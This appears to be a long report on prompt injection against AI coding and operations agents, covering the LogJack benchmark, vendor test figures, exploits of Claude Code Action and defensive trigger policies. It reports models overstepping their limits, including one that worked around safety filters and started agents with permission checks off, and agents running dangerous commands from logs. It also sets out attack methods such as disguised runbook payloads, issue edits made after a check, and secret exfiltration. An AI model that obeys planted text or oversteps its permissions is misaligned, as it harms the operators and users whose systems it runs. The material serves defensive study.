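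Many pull requests from agents get no review, according to research by Duma and colleagues summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). When there is a review, other AI agents do much of it, and the people involved often direct the agent instead of examining the code independently. Human reviewers seem to work harder on AI-written code. Another study cited in the paper examined 278,790 review conversations and found that they went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

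Reviewers also appear to be more careful when they know that a change affects security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which draws on the same collection of about 33,000 agent pull requests as Rabbi's study, found that projects merged the security-related ones less often and took longer to review them. But a malicious patch doesn't have to look security-related, and the astropy patch would have looked like a correction to a calculation.

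Khan also predicts, without giving figures, that developers who keep having to approve Copilot's workflow runs will get tired of it and write a program to approve them automatically, perhaps after a superficial check by another AI model. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch a flaw that somebody has deliberately planted in an agent's pull request, which would settle the question.

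### Why a merge gate is still worth having

Requiring approval before a patch is merged keeps a bad patch from users for a while, even if the reviewer isn't very good. During that time, the project can run its tests and scanners, and a second person may look at the patch. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, a rule against merging patches that fail the tests would have stopped half of the attempts to undo a security fix, without anyone having to recognise an attack.

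The reviewer also has an advantage over a filter that sees only the bug report, because the patch shows what the agent did. Code for calculating astronomical models has no reason to run commands from the computer's settings, however reasonable the "external resolver" sounded in the report. If a patch removes a check, the reviewer can look up the change that added the check, which in the Django case was a security fix. Przymus and colleagues suggest giving repair agents project-specific rules, such as never undoing the fix for a known vulnerability, and checking their patches against those rules.

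A pull request also leaves a record of what changed and who approved it, which makes a bad patch easier to trace and reverse. Przymus and colleagues recommend recording which issue led to each patch, which agent wrote it, and the filter and test results. Khan's attack shows that a link to the issue isn't enough, because the attacker can change the issue's text back, so the project would need to keep a copy of what the agent read.

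But as with Agentjacking, some of the harm happens before the merge. The malicious tests would run while the change is being checked, and Copilot's workflow ran from an unmerged branch. Projects therefore also have to keep secrets out of any job that runs an agent's unreviewed code.

Attackers can also cheaply waste reviewers' time and the project's money. Przymus and colleagues estimate that a false report costs about $0.0003 to generate, while running the repair agent on it costs $0.87 on average. At those prices, a thousand false reports would cost the attacker about 30 cents and the project about $870, not including the time spent reviewing patches.

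## How often do AI models act on planted or misleading text?

AI models vary widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. The broadest comparison is *LogJack*, a test of agents that debug cloud systems, which independent researcher Harsh Shah ran on eight models in April 2026. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B ran the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Newer models are mostly better at resisting such attacks, but a skilled attacker with enough attempts can still succeed.

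### Thirty-two attacks and ten harmless records

Shah stored 42 realistic records in AWS, including application logs, error reports and output from software builds. In 32 of them, Shah planted a command that an attacker might want the agent to run. Some would have given an account extra permissions, copied data to an outsider or changed a setting, and six would have run code of the attacker's choice. The other 10 were controls that described ordinary faults and contained no attack.

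Some payloads were obvious, with words such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others looked like part of the company's routine, such as a log entry that reported a permissions error and gave a fix, citing the number of a made-up operating procedure. A third group split the command over several lines or put it inside structured data.

The agent could read the records and issue commands, but Shah's test program intercepted every command before it took effect. Shah used three versions of the agent's instructions. The standard version said the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A cautious version told it to report its findings and not execute any fixes, and a bolder one told it to execute fixes directly. Shah gave each model each record five times under each version, for a total of 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per version.

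The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent's first dangerous command is exactly the planted one. The influence rate is the share in which the agent runs any dangerous command. All figures below except those in the last column come from trials that used the standard instructions.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous command on a harmless record | Hijack rate when told not to execute fixes |
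|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Commercial filters scanned the records during the test but blocked nothing, so these rates describe the models without outside protection.

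Disguising the planted commands made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one of the obvious payloads in all five trials but ran the command from the made-up operating procedure in all five. Mistral's Devstral also ran a planted command that changed permissions in all five trials, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs". Pasquini and colleagues saw similar results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which ignored stock phrases but accepted a plausible diagnosis.

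The six payloads for running the attacker's code worked on six of the eight models. Llama and Gemini each ran the code in 29 of 30 trials, while the two Claude models never did, even when told to execute fixes directly. That instruction raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, so instructions don't always change an agent's behaviour in the expected direction.

### What a hijack rate of zero leaves out

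Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command first, but it ran a dangerous command in 31 of its 160 attack trials. According to Shah, the planted text led the model to come up with these commands itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 control trials with harmless records, which supports this explanation.

The influence rate may still overstate the harm. Shah counted a command as dangerous if it matched any of a list of text patterns for actions such as changing permissions or firewall rules, deleting something, or trying to read credentials. Nobody checked how accurately the patterns identified dangerous commands, and some of the matches may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

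The hijack rate, on the other hand, may be too low. Shah's program ended each trial at the first dangerous command. If that command was the agent's own idea, the trial couldn't show whether the agent would have run the planted command next. This happened in all 31 of Sonnet's trials with a dangerous command. The agent's command also had to match the planted one word for word, so an agent that changed a small detail didn't count as hijacked.

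Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Shah calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute". An attacker might be able to exploit it by including an obviously malicious part for the model to remove, so that the rest seems safe.

Shah also concludes that detecting an attack doesn't prevent a model from running dangerous commands, but the totals for the Claude models don't establish this. Sonnet identified an injection in 115 of its 160 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31. Those add up to only 146, so Sonnet may have run dangerous commands only in trials where it hadn't identified an injection. The same is true of Opus 4.6, which identified an injection in 128 trials and ran dangerous commands in some. Gemini's edited command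 is better evidence that a model can recognize an attack and still carry out part of it.

### Harm without an attacker

With the harmless records, Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials and Opus 4.6 in 9. Some of these records described resolved incidents and listed the steps taken. Shah included them to see whether a model would repeat those steps. An agent that does so might restore permissions that an engineer has since removed for good reason, even without an attacker.

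Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless records (18%) as with malicious ones (15.6%). The attacks seem to have affected which commands it ran more than how often it ran dangerous ones. The 18% figure is rough, since 9 of 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 31%. Even so, a company that measured only resistance to attacks would have ranked Opus 4.6 second of the eight models and missed that it came second to last with harmless records.

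Newer models also sometimes overstep their limits. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for them reports that, in rare cases, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says these behaviours together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

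That figure isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's 18%, because Shah wrote the control records to tempt a model to overstep, while most responses in everyday use give it no reason to. Anthropic has since reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its set limits.

### Telling the agent not to act

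The cautious instructions in *LogJack* worked well for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. They also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless records, even for Llama.

Tenet had much less success than Shah when it told coding agents to treat outside data as untrusted. Tenet's instruction requires a model to judge whether to believe each piece of text, while a model can follow Shah's even if it believes the planted text completely, as long as it doesn't act on it.

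The cautious agent may still have been fooled. Shah counted commands but not recommendations, so an agent that recommended the attacker's fix in its report would have scored as safe. Pasquini and colleagues would have counted the same report as a successful attack, which is one reason their 90% success rate is higher than the 52.5% for GPT-4o here. If the first agent passes its diagnosis to a second agent that writes the code, as Sentry's can, the instruction doesn't apply to the second agent.

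The price of the instruction is that the agent no longer fixes anything itself.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Shah's models are old by the standards of late 2026. The results for newer ones come mostly from their developers, and they cover coding and the use of tools in general, not cloud logs. They also vary enormously with the effort the attacker makes, as Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, which it released in September and followed with Fable 5.2 in November, show:

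| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on tool use | 15 | No | 0.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fixed attacks on coding | 15 | No | 0.3% within 15 attempts |
| Automated attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes, by training on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes, with longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |

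The fixed attacks come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. People wrote the attacks for public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. These figures include attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, which are the hardest to resist.

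A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, though. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the time of the Fable 5.1 report, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

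Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against older Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios without further training. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, which had done well against the fixed attacks.

The 56.87% for Fable 5.1 includes requests answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's service sends a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter for cybersecurity content flags it. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 never followed the planted instructions in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

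That is an impressive result for Fable 5.1, but the filter didn't choose at random which requests to pass to Opus 4.8. It may have passed on the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the milder ones. The filter can also send customers' requests to Opus 4.8. An operations agent investigating suspicious traffic may well trigger it, and would then be running on the weaker model while someone is attacking it.

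Anthropic considers the Shade tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know the target's set-up or get 200 attempts. That objection is fair for a private company's agent but weaker for agents in public repositories, where an attacker can rehearse on a copy, as Adnan Khan did with Cline's, and make many attempts in private before trying the real target.

OpenAI's figures fall between Anthropic's highest and lowest. In August 2026, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so 2.87% succeeded, compared with 0.01% of direct attacks by the user.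 OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their rates don't show whose models are safer.

The same model can also score very differently on two tests. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in Anthropic's coding test of February 2026. Two months later, it ran the planted command in 8.8% of the trials in *LogJack*. The *LogJack* payloads weren't especially sophisticated and didn't adapt to the model. They may have worked better because a debugging agent searches error reports for fixes, whereas a command in a source file looks out of place. A company choosing a model for an operations agent should therefore seek results from tests that use logs and alerts, but few exist for the newest models.

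*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by PromptArmor, uses longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on that model. The company sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but they fit the pattern in Gray Swan's results, where new attacks succeed on models that had resisted the old ones.

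### What twenty attempts can achieve

Even if a model acts on planted text only a few per cent of the time, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For Opus 4.6 in *LogJack*, p is 8.8%. With 20 attempts, the attacker's chance is 1 − 0.912^20, or about 84%.

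Even Sonnet 4.6's 0% leaves some room for doubt. If a model resists 160 independent attacks, its true hijack rate could still be as high as 2.3%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, 20 attempts would succeed about 37% of the time. The table adds two newer models for comparison:

| Chance per attempt | Where the figure comes from | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
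| 8.8% | Opus 4.6 in *LogJack* | 84% |
| 2.87% | GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's tests | 44% |
| 2.3% | Upper limit for Sonnet 4.6 in *LogJack* | 37% |
| 0.07% | Fable 5.1 against Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1.4% |

However, real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to respond to the same text in the same way. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one payload five times and obeyed another five times. Suppose a model always obeys 8.8% of payloads and never obeys the rest. An attacker who sent one payload 20 times would then have an 8.8% chance of success, the same as from sending it once. To have the 84% chance, the attacker would need to send 20 different payloads.

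In two sets of tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Shade's results show the same pattern. At a success rate of 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed at least once in every scenario, but every attempt against Fable 5.1 failed in 9 of the 40 scenarios.

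The 2.3% upper limit for Sonnet has the same problem. It is valid only if Shah's 160 trials were independent, but they used only 32 payloads, with five responses to each. If Sonnet's five responses to each payload always agreed, the test would be equivalent to 32 trials, and the upper limit would be about 11%.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts, as Tenet's attacking agent did, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Failed attempts can also reveal the attack, since Opus 4.6 identified the injection in 80% of its trials. But this helps the defender only if the agent reports what it found and somebody reads the report before the next attempt.

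### Will better models solve the problem?

There is more reason for optimism than there was a year ago. Strong attacks got through Opus 4.5 about a third of the time within ten attempts, while the fixed attacks on Fable 5.1 rarely worked within fifteen. The tests differ, but that alone can't explain so large an improvement. Cheap models, which projects often use to sort public issues, are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such progress for Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had become too good for the usual tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses for the company to fix.

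ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate against Opus 5 "drops to ~0" with layered defences. The claim therefore covers the model combined with other defences, including a check on incoming text and another on the agent's actions. A stronger version of Shade later succeeded in 18.21% of coding attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. That test used the check on incoming text but not the one on actions.

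A company that upgrades its agent can't assume that every new version will be harder to fool. A blog post by cozypet points out that Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection. Opus 4.8 was also the model answering whenever the stronger attacker beat Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

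Better models have clearly made attacks harder. To beat the best models, an attacker may have to train or rehearse against the target. Many attackers won't bother, and that may be enough protection for an agent that can do nothing worse than mislabel an issue.

A 0.07% success rate per attempt isn't low enough for an unattended agent that can delete data or publish software. An attacker would need about 1,000 different payloads for an even chance of success, but payloads can cost almost nothing to generate, as Przymus and colleagues' false bug reports did. An attacker could avoid attention by spreading the payloads over a thousand projects instead of posting them all in one repository. Many of those projects will use the same model, so a payload that works on one may work on many others before anybody notices the first attack.

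Companies accept that engineers sometimes paste commands from unreliable sources, so requiring an agent never to act on planted text would hold it to a stricter standard than people. *LogJack* doesn't test human engineers on the same records, so it can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 acts on planted text more or less often than the person it would replace. Even if the agent's mistakes are rarer, they can be worse in one respect, because an agent with no memory of an attack is just as vulnerable to the next one, whereas an engineer who has been fooled once may become more suspicious.

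## Who and what should be able to start the agent?

Anyone who can start an agent gets some use of its permissions, so choosing what triggers it is an access-control decision. A company has to check who caused the event, who wrote the text that the agent will read, and whether that text has changed since somebody reviewed it. Many products check only who caused the event, and Anthropic's Claude Code Action did that incorrectly until January 2026.

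### Any GitHub App counted as trusted

By default, the action runs only for people with write access to the repository, which is sensible because they could change the code anyway. But RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that the action also accepted every account whose name had the "bot" ending GitHub gives to GitHub Apps, without checking the account's permissions.

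GitHub Apps are programs that act on GitHub under their own names. An administrator has to install an App on a repository before it can change the code there, which is presumably why Anthropic trusted all Apps. However, anyone can register an App, install it on their own repository, and use its token to open an issue on any public repository. An outsider who wasn't allowed to start the agent directly could therefore start it through an App.

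The vulnerability affected workflows that run a fixed prompt automatically. In the action's other mode, where Claude runs when someone mentions it, a further check ensured that the account belonged to a human.

Anthropic used the automatic mode to triage issues in its own repositories. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message, and Claude ran the commands in it, apparently to recover from the error. The commands exposed the job's environment variables, which Claude wrote into the public issue. These variables included the credentials that the job uses to prove its identity to Anthropic's server. An attacker could exchange them for the token that the server gives the job, which can change the repository's code and workflows.

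A similar workflow ran in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action for every project that automatically takes its latest version. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK tried the attack only in test repositories, and there is no public sign that anyone used it on a real target.

RyotaK reported the hole on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic closed it four days later by applying the human check in automatic mode too. According to a comment in the code, the check is meant to prevent loops between bots. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings, including the ones below, 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total.

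The action now rejects bots unless the project lists them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. Anthropic's *Security* page for the action warns that it doesn't check a listed bot's permissions, so a project that allows all bots lets any App that a stranger creates start the agent. GitHub's Agentic Workflows are stricter, because a listed bot must also be installed on the repository, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*.

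### An official example that let anyone in

On 17 January, RyotaK reported another problem, which didn't require an App. A setting called allowed_non_write_users exempts named people from the write-access check, or everyone if its value is an asterisk. Cline had used the asterisk in its triage workflow. Anthropic had also used it, in its own repository and in the official example for triaging issues, which many projects copied.

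Anthropic's documentation already called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as those for labelling issues. RyotaK points out that even these permissions are fairly broad, because a GitHub token that can label issues can also edit or delete other people's issues. The job also needs a key for Anthropic's models, which is valuable to an attacker. And the action posted a summary of each run on a public page, so an attacker could get a secret out just by getting Claude to include it in the summary.

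Anthropic switched off the summaries by default, but secrets could still leak through GitHub's command for viewing an issue. The command also accepts a web address, so an injected instruction could make Claude call it with an address on the attacker's server that contained a secret. Anthropic restricted the command to issue numbers and began removing secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts. Microsoft then found that Claude's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could still read the key for Anthropic's models. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May.

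RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, recommends not using the setting at all. Projects can search for it automatically with a check like the one described in sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, which flags workflows with the asterisk. Attackers can search for it too, since anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories. The Hacker News reports that an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw probed GitHub workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and elsewhere for configuration mistakes in late February. The bot also tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based reviewer, which refused to follow them.

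### An issue edited between the check and the reading

RyotaK also showed how an attacker could use an open triage workflow to take over a better-protected one. The attacker opens an issue that gets the triage agent to reveal its GitHub token in the public summary. This token can edit issues but not code. When a maintainer later mentions Claude in a new issue, the second workflow starts, and the attacker uses the token to rewrite the issue before Claude reads it. The action approves the run because the maintainer has permission, but Claude reads the attacker's text. The attacker can then steal the job's identity credentials and exchange them for write access to the code.

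According to *Security*, the triage token expires when its job ends, and the edit has to arrive in the short time before Claude fetches the issue. But anyone could start the triage job, so an attacker could keep trying.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Khan's attack on Copilot exploited the same kind of flaw by changing an issue just after a maintainer had assigned it. There is little research on these flaws in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only two papers on them.

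*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes using a model to find pairs of tools where one checks something and the other relies on the result. The system then replaces each risky pair with a single tool, which leaves no pause between the check and the use. For a trigger, the closest equivalent is to give the agent the text that arrived with the event, so it never has to fetch the issue again.

Anthropic instead chose a cutoff time, so the action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. This works only if the action identifies the trigger time correctly, and in August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI found a case in which it didn't. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that when a label started the agent, the action searched the issue's history for the latest time anyone had applied that label.

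Suppose a maintainer applies the label at 10:01. At 10:02, a collaborator who can manage labels but not change code posts a comment, and at 10:03 the collaborator removes and reapplies the label. The collaborator is not allowed to start the agent, but if the maintainer's run is still preparing its prompt, it now uses 10:03 as its cutoff and includes the comment.

In Jha's test, the maintainer asked Claude to copy the latest release-approval value from a discussion into a file, and a comment in the discussion supplied a false value. The test used a local stand-in for the model, so it doesn't measure how a real model would respond. But for the attack to work, a real model would only have to do what the maintainer asked. Resistance to injected instructions wouldn't help much, because the comment contained none.

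Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5. It is harder to exploit than RyotaK's, because the attacker needs a role in the project, a workflow triggered by a label, and good timing. Jha had no confirmation of a fix by 24 August. Jha proposes that the event that authorises a run must also determine what the run may read. GitHub's Agentic Workflows offer a simpler precaution, an optional setting that locks an issue while the agent works on it. An edit made just before the lock takes effect could presumably still get through.

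### A maintainer's click on a stranger's words

Even when a check on who triggered the agent works correctly, the agent can still read an attacker's text. By default, OpenAI's Codex action runs only for people with write access, but its *Security* page notes that a project can let those people start the agent on anyone's content, for instance by labelling a stranger's issue. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* records a flaw of this kind in Anthropic's action, where an outsider's pull request could expose the workflow's secrets once a privileged user or an automatic trigger ran Claude on it.

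Sentry has promoted a similar arrangement for user feedback. A visitor to a public documentation site submits a comment, which becomes a Sentry issue. When somebody assigns that issue, a Cursor agent reads the feedback, writes a pull request and posts a link in Slack. The person who assigns the issue decides to start the agent, but may have only glanced at the comment.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows have a separate control for authorship, called integrity filtering. It ranks each issue, comment and pull request by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. On public repositories, the agent by default sees mainly content from owners, members and collaborators, and code the project has already merged. A maintainer can admit an outsider's issue by adding an approval label.

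*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that attackers can always reword a payload to get past a filter that looks for suspicious text, but that it is harder for a stranger to change their relationship to a project. The group acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account would get past a filter based on that relationship.

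Approval labels may have the same timing problem as Anthropic's action. GitHub's published rules attach the approval to the issue and don't mention the version the maintainer read. An outsider might therefore be able to edit an approved issue without losing the approval. A safer design would cancel the approval after any edit.

### What a signed alert proves

Alerts often reach an agent through a webhook. If the webhook accepted every message, anyone who found its address could start the agent with a fake alert. Many services therefore sign their messages. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* explains how the signatures work.

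GitHub and the receiving program share a secret. For each message, GitHub uses a standard function called HMAC-SHA256 to compute a signature from the secret and the message body:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, body)

GitHub sends the signature along with the body. The receiver computes the signature again from the body and its own copy of the secret, and accepts the message only if the two signatures match. Someone without the secret can't produce a valid signature, and changing even one character of the body invalidates the original one.

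A valid signature therefore proves that the message came from GitHub and wasn't altered on the way, but not that its content is true or safe. When a stranger opens an issue that contains a malicious payload, GitHub signs a notification that includes the payload. A monitoring service that signs its alerts would likewise sign one about a fake error that somebody submitted with a public key.

A signature doesn't prove that a message is new, either. The calculation uses only the secret and the body, so an attacker who captured an old message could send it again, and the signature would still be valid. To catch repeats, the receiver has to keep a record of the messages it has already handled.

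Cursor protects its webhook trigger with a private address and an API key. Checking the key confirms that the caller has it, but doesn't identify who wrote the text in the message.

### Thresholds that outsiders can cross

Unlike a GitHub issue, an alert usually has no author, because it summarises many requests from people who may never have logged in. Companies therefore rely on thresholds rather than authorship to decide when an agent can start. Sentry, for example, requires ten events before its agent starts automatically.

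Requiring a minimum number of errors before the agent starts is a reasonable way to avoid wasting money on rare errors, but it provides almost no security, since an outsider can send enough errors to reach the threshold. Raising it to 1,000 would add little work for an attacker and would delay the response to real faults. The threshold could instead count how many different paying customers have errors, which would be harder to fake, although a business with few customers would then have to wait longer for the agent to start.

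It helps more to separate errors by where they come from. According to Sentry's *Seer Autofix*, customers can limit automation to particular projects or types of issue. A company could send errors from visitors' browsers to one Sentry project and errors from its own servers to a second project, whose key never appears on a web page. If only server errors can start the agent, a stranger can't start it by submitting an invented error with the browser project's public key.

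But a visitor can cause a server error and supply part of its message, as in the attack on SocialNet. A rule that treats all server errors as trusted would not have stopped that attack.

No user triggers a scheduled run, so Anthropic's action skips its write-access check. The agent may still read text from strangers during the run, so scheduling is safe only if the company also controls the agent's input.

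### Limits on runs and on bots that start bots

A company can limit how often the agent starts. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a setting that caps each user at between one and ten runs in a set period, which is 60 minutes by default. People with write access are exempt unless the project decides otherwise. The limit discourages a stranger from opening dozens of issues, though an attacker could get around it by registering more accounts. It doesn't help with alerts that have no user attached.

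For those, the company needs a limit on the agent as a whole. GitHub offers a cooldown, a required wait of five minutes or more between the end of one run and the start of the next. With a five-minute cooldown, an attacker could still cause up to 288 runs a day. Przymus and colleagues estimated that their repair agent cost $0.87 per run, and at that rate 288 runs would cost about $250.

A one-hour cooldown between runs would allow at most 24 runs a day. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, an attacker would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in a day. The limit mainly gives the company time to notice the attack. It also lets an attacker use up the allowance with junk events, which delays the agent's response to real faults. Separate allowances for public and internal events would reduce this problem.

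Other limits apply within a run. GitHub's agent stops after 20 minutes by default. Anthropic's action lets a project cap how many steps Claude takes and how often it calls a particular script. For example, a project might let a triage agent change labels only twice.

Agents can also start one another. If one agent comments whenever an issue changes and another replies to every comment, they could continue running up charges until somebody notices. GitHub prevents the simplest loops by ignoring most events that its built-in github-actions account causes. Anthropic's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a workflow can get around this and call Claude by posting its comment with a personal access token, which makes the comment appear to come from a regular user.

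This is convenient, but it hides that a program posted the comment. If the token belongs to a maintainer and the workflow copies a stranger's text into its comment, Claude's action would probably treat that text as the maintainer's request.

GitHub also lets an agent assign work to only one other agent per run by default. If every agent started three more, the fifth round would add 3⁵, or 243, agents. With a limit of one, the number of new agents per round doesn't grow, but the chain could still continue indefinitely, so it needs a maximum length too.

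An agent that repairs software can also get into a loop by itself. A bad fix causes new errors, which raise an alert, which starts the agent again. The simplest way to break this loop is to send errors in recently repaired code to a person.

### A policy for an agent that fixes production errors

Suppose an online shop has an agent that investigates errors and opens pull requests but cannot merge them. The shop could use the following policy, with limits adjusted to its own traffic:

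| Event | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled test on the shop's own machines fails | Start at once | The shop wrote the test and its data |
| An internal job that handles no outside text crashes | Start at once | Outsiders have little influence over it |
| A page fails for a customer and the server records an error | Queue for a person | A visitor may have caused the error and written part of the message |
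| Somebody submits a browser error, feedback or a public issue | Queue for a person | Anyone can submit one |
| An error appears in code that the agent changed in the past day | Queue for a person | The agent may be in a loop |
| Any event arrives after three automatic runs in an hour | Queue for a person | Something unusual is happening |
| The firewall blocks a request | Never start | The firewall has already stopped it, and the sender chose the text |
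| An alert has no valid signature | Never start | Anyone could have sent it |
| Another bot, or the agent itself, posts a message | Never start | It could cause a loop or pass on a stranger's text |

An engineer who releases an event from the queue should see its full text, including anything that the normal display hides. The system should then save a copy of that text, and the agent should read only the copy. Later alerts should be able to join the run only if they could have started one on their own. Otherwise an outsider could wait for a legitimate run and add text to it. This might be possible with an agent that merges related incidents, such as AWS's.

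Some products can already approximate the queue. Cursor can start an agent when an engineer acknowledges a PagerDuty incident, as well as when PagerDuty creates one. An acknowledgement shows that somebody has taken on the incident, but they may not have read the logs.

When an event starts the agent automatically, there should also be a limit on what the agent can read. An outsider could plant a payload in the logs, then overload the site until a scheduled test fails and starts the agent. The agent should therefore read only the test's own record, the code and recent changes to the code. If it needs the public logs, it must stop and ask a person.

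This policy gives up much of these agents' appeal. A page that fails for a customer at 2am stays broken until an engineer looks at the queue, which is the situation Sentry advertises its agent for. The shop can recover some of the lost speed by having its own machine open the failing page with harmless test data. If the page fails again, the agent can start immediately from the record of that test.

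That works when a page is broken for everybody, but not when an error depends on what a particular customer typed, such as a name with an unusual character. On a public site, these may be a large share of all errors. Before turning the policy on, the shop could apply it to the previous month's alerts and count how many would have had to wait.

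## Can untrusted text be filtered or removed before the agent reads it?

A company can try to keep an attacker's words away from its agent by running a detector that blocks malicious text or by removing everything outsiders wrote. Detectors have mostly failed to spot false repair advice in logs. Removal stopped every attack when Pasquini and colleagues tried it, but it only suits agents that can do their job without the removed text.

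### What detectors caught in logs

Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks on operations agents with three detectors in place: Microsoft's commercial service PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 model, and DataSentinel, a language model trained against simulated attackers who try to evade it. Each detector checked every line of telemetry and system output separately.

PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed every payload, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three detectors flagged a clean line, so stricter settings might have caught more.

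In *LogJack*, Shah also ran the test records past four filters, with similar results:

| Filter | Malicious records flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source detector | 1 of 32, plus a false alarm on a harmless record |
| AWS's Bedrock guardrail | Doesn't inspect the results of an agent's tool calls |

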